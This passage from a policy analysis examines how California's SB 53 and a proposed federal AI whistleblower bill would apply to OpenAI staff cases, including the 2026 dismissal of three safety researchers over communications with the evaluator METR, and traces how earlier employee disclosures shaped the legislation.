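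| Former staff who gave Vox the exit contracts | No | No |
| Anonymous sources who spoke to the *Washington Post* | No | No |

Aschenbrenner would gain the most from the Senate bill. If he could prove that the memo contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired him for the alleged leak alone. However, he wrote to directors of the charity that controlled the company, so OpenAI could argue that they did not supervise him "at the employer".

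Kokotajlo's result is more surprising, because supporters of new laws often cite his case, and Sayidali and colleagues begin their article with it. Publicity protected him better than SB 53 or the Senate bill would have, because both protect reports to particular people, whereas he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public. Under either law, a company could probably still pay a departing employee never to criticise it, as long as she remained free to go to the authorities.

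Whistleblower law is not designed for people who can dismiss the chief executive, as the directors could. They needed different protection because their main worries were a lawsuit and the loss of their seats, and nobody could threaten their salaries in the usual way.

Neither law protects people who talk to the press, and there is some justification for that. The unilateralist's curse is a smaller problem when an official can check a claim before anyone else hears it, and a report to the attorney general is unlikely to help a thief. But in 2024 reporters got results much faster than regulators. Unless the agencies improve, a law that protects only official reports directs people to the routes with the weakest record. The Institute notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, so an employee might make a protected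 report about a catastrophe and see nothing happen.

OpenAI's planned share offering could also bring its staff under Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Misleading investors about the safety of a company's models might count as such fraud.

### The dismissals of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against him.

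The timing is suspicious, but it isn't enough to show why OpenAI removed the executive. An executive can be right about a product and also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a real complaint as a pretext for removing someone it finds difficult. To judge, outsiders would need the complaint, the evidence behind it and the dates when managers learned of it, none of which OpenAI has published.

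SB 53 would probably not help her if she sued, because harm to children from sexual content is not one of the catastrophic risks it covers. She might rely on section 1102.5 if she had reason to think the product would break the law. The Senate bill would suit her case better because it covers dangers to public health, which need not be catastrophic.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

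The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, the evaluation group it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. METR published a detailed report on the break-in in late August. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

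The public does not know what information the three passed on, whether METR was entitled to it, or whether they all did the same thing. The report describes Korbak's and Balesni's work but not Wang's. OpenAI needs rules about sensitive material even with an evaluator it trusts, and a well-meaning researcher could break them. But if Korbak's account is complete, OpenAI invited an outside group to investigate and then dismissed an employee over how he spoke to it. METR could confirm or correct part of this, if its agreement with OpenAI allows.

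These dismissals are the clearest test so far of SB 53, which was in force at the time. As safety researchers, all three were probably covered employees. But the law does not protect what they told METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. They would have a better claim if they had also raised a catastrophic risk with managers and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal. None of them is known to have sued.

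Korbak's position also reveals a wider gap. Governments and companies increasingly rely on independent evaluators, who depend on staff to explain what happened inside the company. But neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill lists evaluators among those to whom staff can make protected disclosures, and SB 53 doesn't protect the evaluators themselves. Adding approved evaluators to the list would be a fairly small change, and much less risky than protecting every leak to the press.

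An Anthropic researcher's resignation in 2026 reportedly prompted a Senate bill, but laws against retaliation do little for people who leave by choice, unless the company later withholds equity or tries to enforce a contract. The most important question for them is how much they may reveal after leaving.

### How much of this came from the disclosures?

The federal bill's sponsors link it directly to the exit contracts. Senator Chris Coons's office gave restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the reason for the bill in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley's office also mentioned his 2024 letter to Altman. Twenty-two advocacy groups cited the June 2024 statement by current and former AI company employees when they wrote to the committee in support of the bill.

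Other lawmakers involved had also followed the disclosures closely. Josh Hawley, one of the bill's original sponsors, had questioned Toner at the Senate hearing. Trahan had written to Altman about the open letter's concerns in August 2024, two years before she and Obernolte released their draft. The Senate bill's clause on security vulnerabilities closely matches Aschenbrenner's and Saunders's complaints, but the sponsors emphasised contracts in their announcements, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

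In California, the open letter seems to have strengthened an effort that had already begun. A legislator introduced SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in February 2024, four months before the letter appeared. A committee analysis of the bill for the Assembly later quoted the letter as a reason for stricter duties. The governor vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 followed the next year. Anthropic supported SB 53, which probably made it harder for opponents to argue that no AI company could accept such rules.

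The disclosures were therefore the federal sponsors' main example, and probably explain why Congress has a separate AI whistleblower bill. By 2026 lawmakers also had accidents to respond to. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) described a congressman who wanted a committee to take up a different AI bill that September, with new language prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. By then Grassley's bill was competing for attention with dozens of others (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

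### More open or more guarded?

AI companies now publish more about safety than they did in 2023, partly because California requires it. OpenAI let METR investigate an embarrassing incident, and METR published what it found. Former OpenAI employees can also criticise the company more freely than they could before May 2024.

Current employees seem to have less freedom to decide what information to share. OpenAI restricted access to sensitive projects from 2024, and in 2026 it dismissed three researchers over how they handled information. Better security, which Aschenbrenner had asked for, explains some of this. But it also means fewer people know enough to notice a problem, and those who do are easier to identify if they report it.

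The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated their dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement about safety. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened from the number of complaints, because fewer complaints could mean that staff are satisfied or afraid. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors might help show which, but the law does not require companies to publish them.
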